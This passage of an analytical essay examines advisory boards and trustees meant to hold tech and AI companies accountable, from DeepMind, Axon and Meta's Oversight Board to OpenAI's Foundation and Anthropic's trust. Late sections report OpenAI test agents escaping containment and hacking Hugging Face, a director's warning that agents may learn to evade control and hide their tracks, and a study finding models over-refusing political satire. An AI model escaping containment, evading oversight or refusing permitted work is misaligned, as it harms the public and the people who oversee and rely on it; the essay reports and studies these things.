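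By then the panel had accepted some limits on its independence. It agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice of anything it published outside the annual report, and DeepMind still made the final decision on new members. The previously unpaid reviewers were to receive £6,157 a year. This was sensible, since some of them couldn't afford to keep working for nothing, but it made them a little more dependent on the company.

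In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been set up for a British business and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global one. According to Medical Device Network, Google announced no plans to create a similar panel or to keep publishing its hospital contracts. Google later decided to retire Streams, and Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, one of the London trusts using the app, stopped at the end of July 2021, according to the trust's *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care*.

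In *A New model for oversight of technology companies*, Huppert calls the experiment "a mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved how DeepMind Health worked but failed to show the public that the company deserved trust. Even the lack of confidentiality clauses had a drawback. DeepMind could tell the reviewers anything about itself, but nobody could tell them about Alphabet matters that required a non-disclosure agreement. So they knew a great deal about the subsidiary but much less about the parent company, which could undo DeepMind's promises.

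### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board consisted of experts in technology, policing and privacy, who understood that they could only advise. They saw products the company was still considering and could warn the public about them.

For several years this seemed to work. In 2019 the board's first report found face recognition too unreliable for body cameras. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) reports that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed to keep it off the cameras, citing "serious ethical concerns" as well as technical limits. Board members also credited themselves with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media and to support legislation on licence plate readers. They insisted that the company's ultimate customer should be the community rather than the police.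 Axon responded by creating a Community Advisory Coalition, in which community leaders comment on its products.

Axon's ethics board broke with the company over drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use the drones only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against it. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

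On 2 June, shortly after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Smith announced a far larger plan to develop Taser drones and station them in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this plan, and for years it had warned the company against constant live surveillance. Its members begged Axon to hold back before the announcement, and nine of them resigned four days after it. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accepted that Axon was free to reject their advice, as it had before, but objected that it had broken a commitment to consult them.

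Axon halted the project the same day (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). Smith said he had meant the announcement to start a public discussion. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, said in Fronteras Desk's article of the same title that this amounted to "jumping over the head of the board". The resignations probably helped to stop the drone, but Axon was also under pressure from the public. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine who resigned, also thanked the many people who had protested on social media.

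Neither of the board's two best-known successes was secure. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) noted that the company had only "paused" its work on the drone. Reilly's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reports that Axon later bought a maker of military drones. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare passers-by with a list of 6,341 people. Smith told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Daily Herald, that the trial was "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch. Friedman complained that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting. Alberta's privacy commissioner found that the police had not obtained the necessary approval, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

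### OpenAI's advisers and "adult mode"

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Its eight members were specialists in how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy use of AI. Many of them had already advised OpenAI informally, for instance on parental controls.

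Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," he wrote. The post surprised and annoyed OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

In January 2026 OpenAI told the council that "adult mode" would go ahead. All eight members reportedly objected, and a phrase from the discussions, "sexy suicide coach", made headlines. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would almost certainly get access to adult mode (Engadget, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, 2026). The worry about children was well founded, because the company's age check had an error rate of about 12%.

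OpenAI kept working on adult mode. In early March it postponed the launch indefinitely, saying it wanted to concentrate on products that mattered to more people, but insisted that the feature was still coming. The Decoder reports that internal concerns and technical problems also played a part. The council's warning may have been among those concerns, but bad publicity about it cannot explain the delay, because the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the dispute only after the postponement.

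The same council seems to have had an easier time with less contentious work. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) lists it among the experts who helped with a "trusted contact" feature, which lets adult users name someone they trust. That feature didn't require OpenAI to drop a product its chief executive had already announced.

### What made companies listen

| Board | Notice before the decision | Publication | What the company did |
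| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's council | A draft policy to review at its first meeting | Google planned a summary | Dissolved the council before it met |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Broad access to the business, but not to Alphabet's plans | Free to publish, later with five days' notice for anything beyond the annual report | Published contracts and involved patients more, then passed the work to Google |
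| Axon's board | Consulted on the small drone trial, bypassed on the large plan | Public reports | Kept face recognition off its cameras until 2025, and paused the drone |
| OpenAI's council | Consulted after the company had decided | Warning emerged through the press | Delayed adult mode, partly for other reasons |

Timing seems to have mattered a lot. Axon followed advice on face recognition, and DeepMind followed advice on contracts, while they could still do so without embarrassment. By the time boards objected to the Taser drone and to adult mode, a chief executive had already promised the product publicly or was about to. Early notice therefore helps advisers more than a later meeting does, even a candid one.

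The right to publish helped in a less dramatic way, because DeepMind knew that the reviewers would report each year on whether it had done as they asked. By the second report, it had a list of actions to show them. But publication could not save the panel. The reviewers warned in print that DeepMind's promises might not outlast a decision by its owners, and five months later DeepMind announced the move to Google.

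The force of a threat to resign depends on how much the company needs its advisers' good name. Axon sells to public bodies, so losing most of its ethics board in one day was damaging. Acquisti's resignation was the first event to damage the credibility of Google's council, and the staff protest soon damaged it further. OpenAI also had something to lose, since it cited its council when it described its safety work. But members can carry out this threat only once. After June 2022 most of the people who had restrained Axon were outside the company, and when it returned to face recognition, Friedman could only criticise it through the press.

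These cases bear on a common accusation, that such boards are "ethics washing": a company appoints them to look responsible and carries on as before. In 2019 KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* asked how much substance lay behind the industry's ethics campaigns. Huppert says that many advisory groups are indeed ethics washing but that his was not, and the evidence supports him. A company that wanted only a good image had no reason to pay for a security audit it could not suppress. (He once asked Microsoft's health division whether it would allow a similar audit. It declined, on the grounds that it already knew its software was secure.)

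The accusation is false if it means that advice never changes anything. A weaker version is better supported, that companies took advice when they had to give up little and followed it for as long as it suited them. Axon's restraint on face recognition is the hardest case to interpret. Smith gave technical limits as one of his reasons in 2019, so the company may have given up little more than a product that didn't yet work. DeepMind wanted to win the public's trust, and opening its contracts served that aim. On the evidence available, none of the four boards made its company permanently give up something valuable that it was ready to sell.

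The public chose none of these advisers and could not remove them. Huppert wondered why people should have trusted his panel to represent them, and he had no good answer beyond the members' reputations. Axon's board tried to bring in people affected by police technology, but the company also created the coalition that resulted. Altman was right that nobody had elected OpenAI to police the world's morals, but his eight advisers were also unelected, and he was free to overrule them.

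## Has Meta's Oversight Board changed what the company does?

Unlike those four boards, Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company. Meta has promised to obey when the Board orders Facebook, Instagram or Threads to restore or remove a post. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and systems, which the company must answer in public but may refuse. Since 2021 the Board has corrected many faults in how Meta enforces its rules, but it has had much less influence on the largest decisions about the rules themselves.

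### How a post reaches the Board

Mark Zuckerberg first spoke of a structure "almost like a Supreme Court" for his company in April 2018, about a week before he appeared at a congressional hearing (Douek, 2024, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*). Law professor Noah Feldman had suggested the idea to executives that January. Meta then wrote a charter setting out the Board's powers and funded a trust to pay for its work. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020.

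The charter allows for 40 members, but the Board has never come close and recently had 21. They include law professors, journalists and former politicians, and each may serve up to three terms of three years. Under the charter, Meta picked the first co-chairs and then chose the other founding members jointly with them. Since then, a committee of the Board has selected new members, and the trustees have formally appointed them. Meta cannot fire members, and nobody who works or used to work for the company can join.

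A case usually begins with a user who has exhausted Meta's appeals, though Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and under its charter it must favour those most likely to guide future decisions. It invites public comments, questions Meta and publishes its reasoning, which draws on Meta's policies and international human rights law. The ruling covers the disputed post and identical posts in a similar context. The charter provides no way to enforce the ruling, but according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta has kept its promise to comply.

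The Board can attach policy recommendations to a ruling, and Meta has 60 days to respond to them publicly. The Board also gives general advice when Meta asks for it. Both arrangements are close to "comply or explain", in which a company either follows a recommendation or gives its reasons for not doing so.

The Board's binding power is narrow. As Douek notes, Meta gave it no authority over advertising, groups, the design of its platforms or how widely posts spread on them. At first the Board couldn't review posts that Meta had decided to leave up, and it couldn't review decisions about whole accounts until it began a pilot in 2026.

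The Board also rules on very few posts. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions that year, or one decision for about every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-one of those decisions were summary decisions, which the Board generally issues when Meta has already reversed itself after being asked about a post. A third of the appeals came from the United States and Canada, and only 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. Nearly all of Meta's users can benefit from the Board only through its recommendations.

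### What counts as "implemented"

Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by 31 December 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The Board says that Meta has implemented 75% of the more than 300 it has made. The Board's annual report puts the figure at 74%, but that also counts recommendations that Meta was still working on or said it was already doing. In August 2025, the Board broke the total down as follows:

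| Status, as judged by the Board | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this, or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
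| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

The first four rows make up 77% of the total, slightly more than the Board's headline figure. But published evidence showed full implementation of fewer than one recommendation in five, and full or partial implementation of about a third. Saying that Meta "implemented 75%" is therefore too generous. The true share is probably higher than a third, since Meta may have carried out some recommendations without documenting it, but nobody outside the company can check.

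Meta also tracks the Board's recommendations itself, using a looser standard. In an appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta gave updates on 89 recommendations and marked 21 of them "complete", including some that had failed the Board's test. For example, the Board wanted researchers who had lost access to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, to get access to its replacement within three weeks. It asked for a list of the former users and how long each had waited. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, but pointed to a new application portal and marked the item complete. The Board had also asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could continue their work with the new tool. Meta marked that item complete too, citing its public log of improvements and its ongoing conversations with users.

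The Board's recommendation on elections shows why the labels matter. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta for a way to evaluate its election work, including public metrics. Meta said in June 2025 that it had done this, with a framework of eight "pillars". In October 2026 it wrongly removed accounts belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement in the United States, and it wrongly applied its fraud rules to advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election. Meta apologised for the "No Kings" removal and blamed an automated system that reacted to a spike in "reading" behaviour, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). The Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published no measure of how well its election enforcement worked.

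### Measuring the effect of one recommendation

The Board's best-documented effect on speech concerns the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr". Meta used to remove posts that applied the word to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it assumed the word was praise. "Shaheed" led to more removals under Meta's content rules than any other word. In 2024 the Board pointed out that people also use it in news reports and neutral discussion, and advised Meta to remove such posts only when they contained signals of violence or praised people on the list. Meta adopted most of the advice.

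The Board's data team then used Meta's research library to count posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. In a sample of 31,498 posts, the team found 19.5% more per day from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024.

Some of that increase probably comes from the new rule, since Meta had been removing so many of these posts. But people also use the word more during a war, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that effect from the rule's. The second period also includes January 2025, when Meta relaxed enforcement generally. A comparison with similar Arabic words that the rule change did not affect would have been more convincing.

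The Board also changed "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Harmful posts could stay up for days or months while they waited for review. The Board made 32 recommendations, and Meta admitted to "a lack of governance". Meta later reported that resolution times fell by 96% for 90% of the tasks in the review queues between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. The figure is Meta's own, but the Board's advice is a more plausible cause here, because the delay was internal to the company and the Board had asked Meta to clear the backlog.

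### The overhaul of January 2025

In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Users could now call gay people mentally ill or refer to women as "household objects or property". Meta also stopped scanning proactively for less serious violations. Zuckerberg said the old approach had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship".

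Meta did not consult the Board about any of this, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, although it had sometimes asked for advice on major policy changes. Zuckerberg had justified creating the Board by saying that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety on its own. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reported that critics were now asking what the Board was for.

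In April, in its first rulings since the overhaul, the Board said Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had published nothing to show whether it had studied their effect on human rights. It made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess the risks in countries at war or in crisis. Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reports that in the same rulings the Board let Meta leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms and ordered it to remove others containing racist slurs. Meta welcomed the rulings that left up or restored content, and did not comment on those that required removals. The company promised to answer the recommendations within 60 days.

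In one recommendation, the Board asked Meta to test Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections that replaced American fact-checkers, and publish the results every six months. At the end of 2025 Meta listed the item as "in progress" and was still "assessing feasibility". Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)* reported that Meta had by then asked the Board for advice on taking Community Notes abroad, but only on which countries, if any, to leave out.

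Meta broke no promise to the Board when it rewrote its content rules in January 2025. The charter required Meta to obey the Board's rulings on posts and respond to its recommendations, but not to ask the Board before changing the rules. The Board could still apply human rights standards to posts under the new policy, and its orders to remove slurs show that this power had some value. But it could use that power only a few dozen times a year, while the new rules applied to billions of users.

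### A watchdog paid by the company it watches

Meta put $130 million into the Board's trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. In 2024, it promised at least $30 million a year for three more years. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't punish a ruling by taking money back, but it can decline to add more.

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts, and staff expected layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the Board. On 28 May, the Board's co-chair announced new funding to secure its work through 2028 (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The Board did not disclose the amount, but heise reported it as $13 million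 (*Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*).

A horizon of about two years makes it hard to keep experienced staff or start a long investigation. It also means the Board's leaders have to negotiate with Meta over their future while judging its conduct. This has not obviously softened them. In September 2026, four months after the extension, the Board called Meta's rules on AI-generated content "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally*), and its complaint about elections followed in October. Any influence on which cases the Board takes would be harder to detect, though, because outsiders can't easily tell why it passed over a case.

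A permanent endowment would make the Board much less dependent on Meta for money. At a 4% annual return, $750 million would pay out $30 million a year indefinitely. Other customers would also help, and Meta has long encouraged the Board to find additional funding. But the Board can't work for AI companies unless Meta agrees to amend the Board's legal documents. So Meta can both decline to renew its funding and stop the Board from replacing it with income from AI companies.

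### The argument over legitimacy

Many early critics rejected the Board, calling it a "sham" and "toothless". Some argued that taking part would lend respectability to a company that should face regulation. Kate Klonick, a law professor who had observed the Board's creation, was more hopeful. She argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2020 that it could set a precedent for giving users a role in governing platforms and a right to fair procedure.

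Blayne Haggart and Clara Iglesias Keller raised a more basic democratic objection in *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance* (2021). A body can follow fair procedures and produce good results without giving the people it governs any control over it, and Haggart and Iglesias Keller found the Board weak on such control. This seems right. Users can appeal and submit comments, of which the Board has received more than 11,000, but they can't choose or remove its members. The Board's usual defence is that its members come from many countries and apply human rights law that states have already accepted, which may improve its decisions but doesn't make the members anyone's representatives.

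Douek thinks both the Board's early critics and its admirers missed something. She compares the Board to courts under authoritarian governments, which may allow judges real independence as long as they stay away from subjects that matter to the regime. Even so, she finds that the Board pushed against its limits and won reforms that campaigners had sought for years. But she complains that it became widely accepted without doing the hardest parts of its job. It cites human rights law but rarely explains how rules written for governments should apply to a company. It tracks the changes Meta makes more carefully than their effects on people. It also avoids final answers in the most contentious cases.

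The suspension of Donald Trump in 2021 fits this last criticism. The Board agreed that Meta had been right to restrict his accounts after the Capitol riot, but ruled that an "indefinite" suspension broke the company's rules. It left Meta to choose a proper penalty, and Meta chose two years. This was defensible, because a court can also send a sentence back to the body that imposed it. But Meta had asked the Board for help with an unusually hard decision, and the Board returned most of that decision to Meta.

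Since Douek wrote, the Board has published more data on results, including the "shaheed" figures. This partly answers her second complaint, but an increase in posts does not by itself show that people are better off.

In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Board member Suzanne Nossel responds to critics who call the Board toothless. She concedes that its powers are "sharply limited" and argues that this strengthens the case for giving users proper recourse. This is a good reply to critics who would rather have no Board, but not to those who want a regulator instead.

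### Looking for a role in AI

Nossel was writing about Anthropic, which had just published its constitution for Claude. She objected that the document set out how the model should behave but gave users no rights. She wanted users to have explanations when Claude refused a request and a way to challenge harmful answers, and she wanted an independent body to review the company's choices. The Board as a whole has not adopted her views.

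*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), by two other members, Yoshino and Lemos, sets out minimum conditions for an AI oversight body, including irrevocable funding, fixed terms, members from around the world, published reasons for its decisions, and a public response from the company to each one. The Board already has most of these, and they did not help it in January 2025. The list does not include a duty for the company to consult the body before a major change.

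The Board's methods would suit rulings on a chatbot's refusals better than decisions to train or release a major model. Chatbots refuse requests often, and a ruling on one refusal could guide many more, much as a ruling on a post does. Frontier developers make training and release decisions far less often, and a body that waits for users to appeal would act too late to influence them.

In July 2026 the Oversight Board published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, its first study of language models. The researchers tested ten models from six companies in March, using seven prompts about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524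 responses.

Two of the prompts asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical poem. The models refused 34% of these requests when they concerned the restrictive countries and 14% when they concerned the others. The researchers sent every request from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied. Refusals varied widely by model:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
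| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The difference between the two groups appeared in requests for flyers and poems but not in requests for opinions, which the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate for flyers and poems, so local law can't be the whole explanation. The comparison also covers only ten places, and the researchers used only English. The Board acknowledges that it can't tell whether the pattern comes from training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. Still, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 Fast suggests that developers can avoid the pattern.

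The Board asked developers to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when legal restrictions shape an answer. Meta has to respond to the Board's formal recommendations within 60 days, but no AI developer has to reply to the Board about its models. The Board's binding power covers only what people post on Meta's platforms, not Meta's own models.

No AI developer has accepted the Board's jurisdiction. Engadget reported in April that some had privately said they were open to working with it, but none had said so publicly. The Board had been asking Meta since the previous autumn for the changes to its legal documents that this work would require. Meta had not agreed, and it has a commercial reason to hesitate, because Board members who have spent years learning how its systems work would be advising its competitors.

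## Can trustees with legal power hold an AI company to a public purpose?

Meta's Oversight Board has no say in who runs Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic went further by giving legal power over their boards to people whose duty is to a public purpose rather than to profit. These people are the directors of a nonprofit that controls the business at OpenAI, and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic.

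### The dismissal that lasted four days

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, capped what investors could earn and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Investors elected none of the directors, and even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

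On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director, for not being "consistently candid". A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Altman returned four days after he was dismissed, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

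The board lost because its legal control did not extend to the people and computers that made OpenAI valuable. Staff expected to sell some of their equity in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal looked unlikely to go ahead if Altman left. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology. Other investors pressed the directors to back down.

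In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had said the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. The directors' view was defensible, since they owed shareholders nothing. But a collapse would have moved the same researchers and much of the technology to Microsoft, where no nonprofit could overrule management. The directors also never explained in detail what Altman had been less than candid about, so outsiders had little reason to side with them.

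### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI later sought a more conventional structure. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, says earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly making charitable grants, with little control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could object to a restructuring, and in October 2025 they accepted a different deal. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and kept control of the business.

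Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had fought the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the two officials won. These matter most for safety:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. It can also dismiss them, although Not For Private Gain points out that this second right is not exclusive.
- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
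- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures. It can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The nonprofit's board must report to the attorneys general's offices twice a year and senior company staff four times a year, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governing rights.

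The rule about ignoring profit is stronger than anything in the ethics boards' terms, and it protects a director who wants to hold back a lucrative model. But it is very hard to check because it governs directors' motives when they vote. A director who wants a release for commercial reasons can usually justify it by the mission, for instance by arguing that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead.

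The committee's power to halt a release is easier to observe. Normally, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can then overrule a decision to release it. This power would have been useful in 2023, when the board's main recourse was to fire the chief executive. Stopping one model threatens the staff's equity much less than removing their leader does, so employees have less reason to revolt.

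The weak point is that many of the same people sit on both boards. When OpenAI struck the deal, it said that everyone on the nonprofit's board would also serve on the company's board, some only as observers, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Aprill thinks the settlement is better than the earlier proposals but finds it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" when sitting on both boards. Delaware tried to limit the overlap by requiring that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The chair, Zico Kolter, met the condition. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board about seven weeks before the deadline, appears to be the second. He attends the company's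 board as a nonvoting observer.

The concessions may not be permanent either. OpenAI may want to sell shares to the public. If its structure lowers the share price, a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement.

### A director's warning

Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of Anthropic's first trustees, has served on both of the bodies discussed here. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote on 9 September that AI companies in general, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and acknowledged that these estimates were subjective.

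Christiano reasoned that fully automated AI research might speed up progress so much that six months would bring more algorithmic advances than the previous decade. He also reasoned that because developers train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, the agents may learn to evade human control and hide their tracks. He expected that superintelligence built without better alignment would permanently escape human control, and that most people could die.

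Few company directors introduce themselves this way. The statement shows that OpenAI was willing to appoint a critic, or at least someone who would speak plainly. Christiano said he was encouraged by how seriously his new colleagues took these issues. He also told readers to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That advice is sound for his own committee too, because outsiders can't see what its members ask for or whether they get it.

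### Two pauses and a lawsuit

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access.

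It is unclear what part the Safety and Security Committee played in either pause. The undertaking to California explicitly mentions the committee's power to halt a release. The committee can also require changes to safety procedures, and a halt to training could count as one, but executives can order such a halt themselves. Both pauses followed embarrassing failures, so the company had its own reasons to stop. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that the committee restrains OpenAI.

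The failure that preceded the August pause led to a lawsuit. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but still tested them without proper oversight, in an environment with flaws they could exploit. The complaint says that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

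IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose job is to keep the business safe. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither claim is for breach of the 2025 agreement. It wants a judge to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

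OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman pointed to the detailed reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet ruled on the claims. If they are true, they also reflect badly on the committee, which had held its power over safety procedures for about nine months when the agents escaped. Either the committee didn't know how weak the testing environment was, or it accepted the risk, or its demands did not fix the problem.

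### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic announced its trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis. It argued that AI could do enormous harm to people who never deal with the company, while corporate law lets only stockholders elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could consider other people's interests but were not answerable to those people. It therefore created the trust as a stockholder with no interest in profit.

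The trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing and exists to let the trust elect and remove directors. This power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account from the trust's designers, says the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board now has seven seats.

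The company's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors, and each serves a one-year term. Only one of the original five remains, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the others as of 21 October:

- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
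- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist who also belongs to a group that advises the US government on defence

The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had given it up in August to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper, but trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and a trustee who hopes for a job there has something to gain from pleasing its managers. Barring trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust would remove this temptation.

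The trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, but they can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to act through the directors they elect. A decision to release a dangerous model might never reach those directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that management defer to the board on such decisions.

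### The founders' share

Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing, described five classes of common stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out who holds them.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
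| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |
| N | Strategic business partners | None on general matters | Yes |

Class F is a single share that carries 50.1% of general votes, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each founder still at the company gets one vote on how to cast those votes. Even if public investors bought every other share, they could not outvote the founders on general matters. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster profits, but it also makes the founders by far the strongest group outside the trust.

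The trust has less control over the board than news reports suggest when they say, as they usually do, that it controls four of the seven seats. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors by itself. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders have a majority among them. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

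So in a serious dispute the trust can count on three of the seven directors. Its fourth vote would have to come from a director acceptable to the founders, although that director might prove independent of both sides. The trust can refuse to nominate a candidate it dislikes, but leaving the seat empty may not help. The chief executive broke tied board votes under the charter in force before the listing. If the new charter keeps that rule, Amodei's side would win a three-to-three vote.

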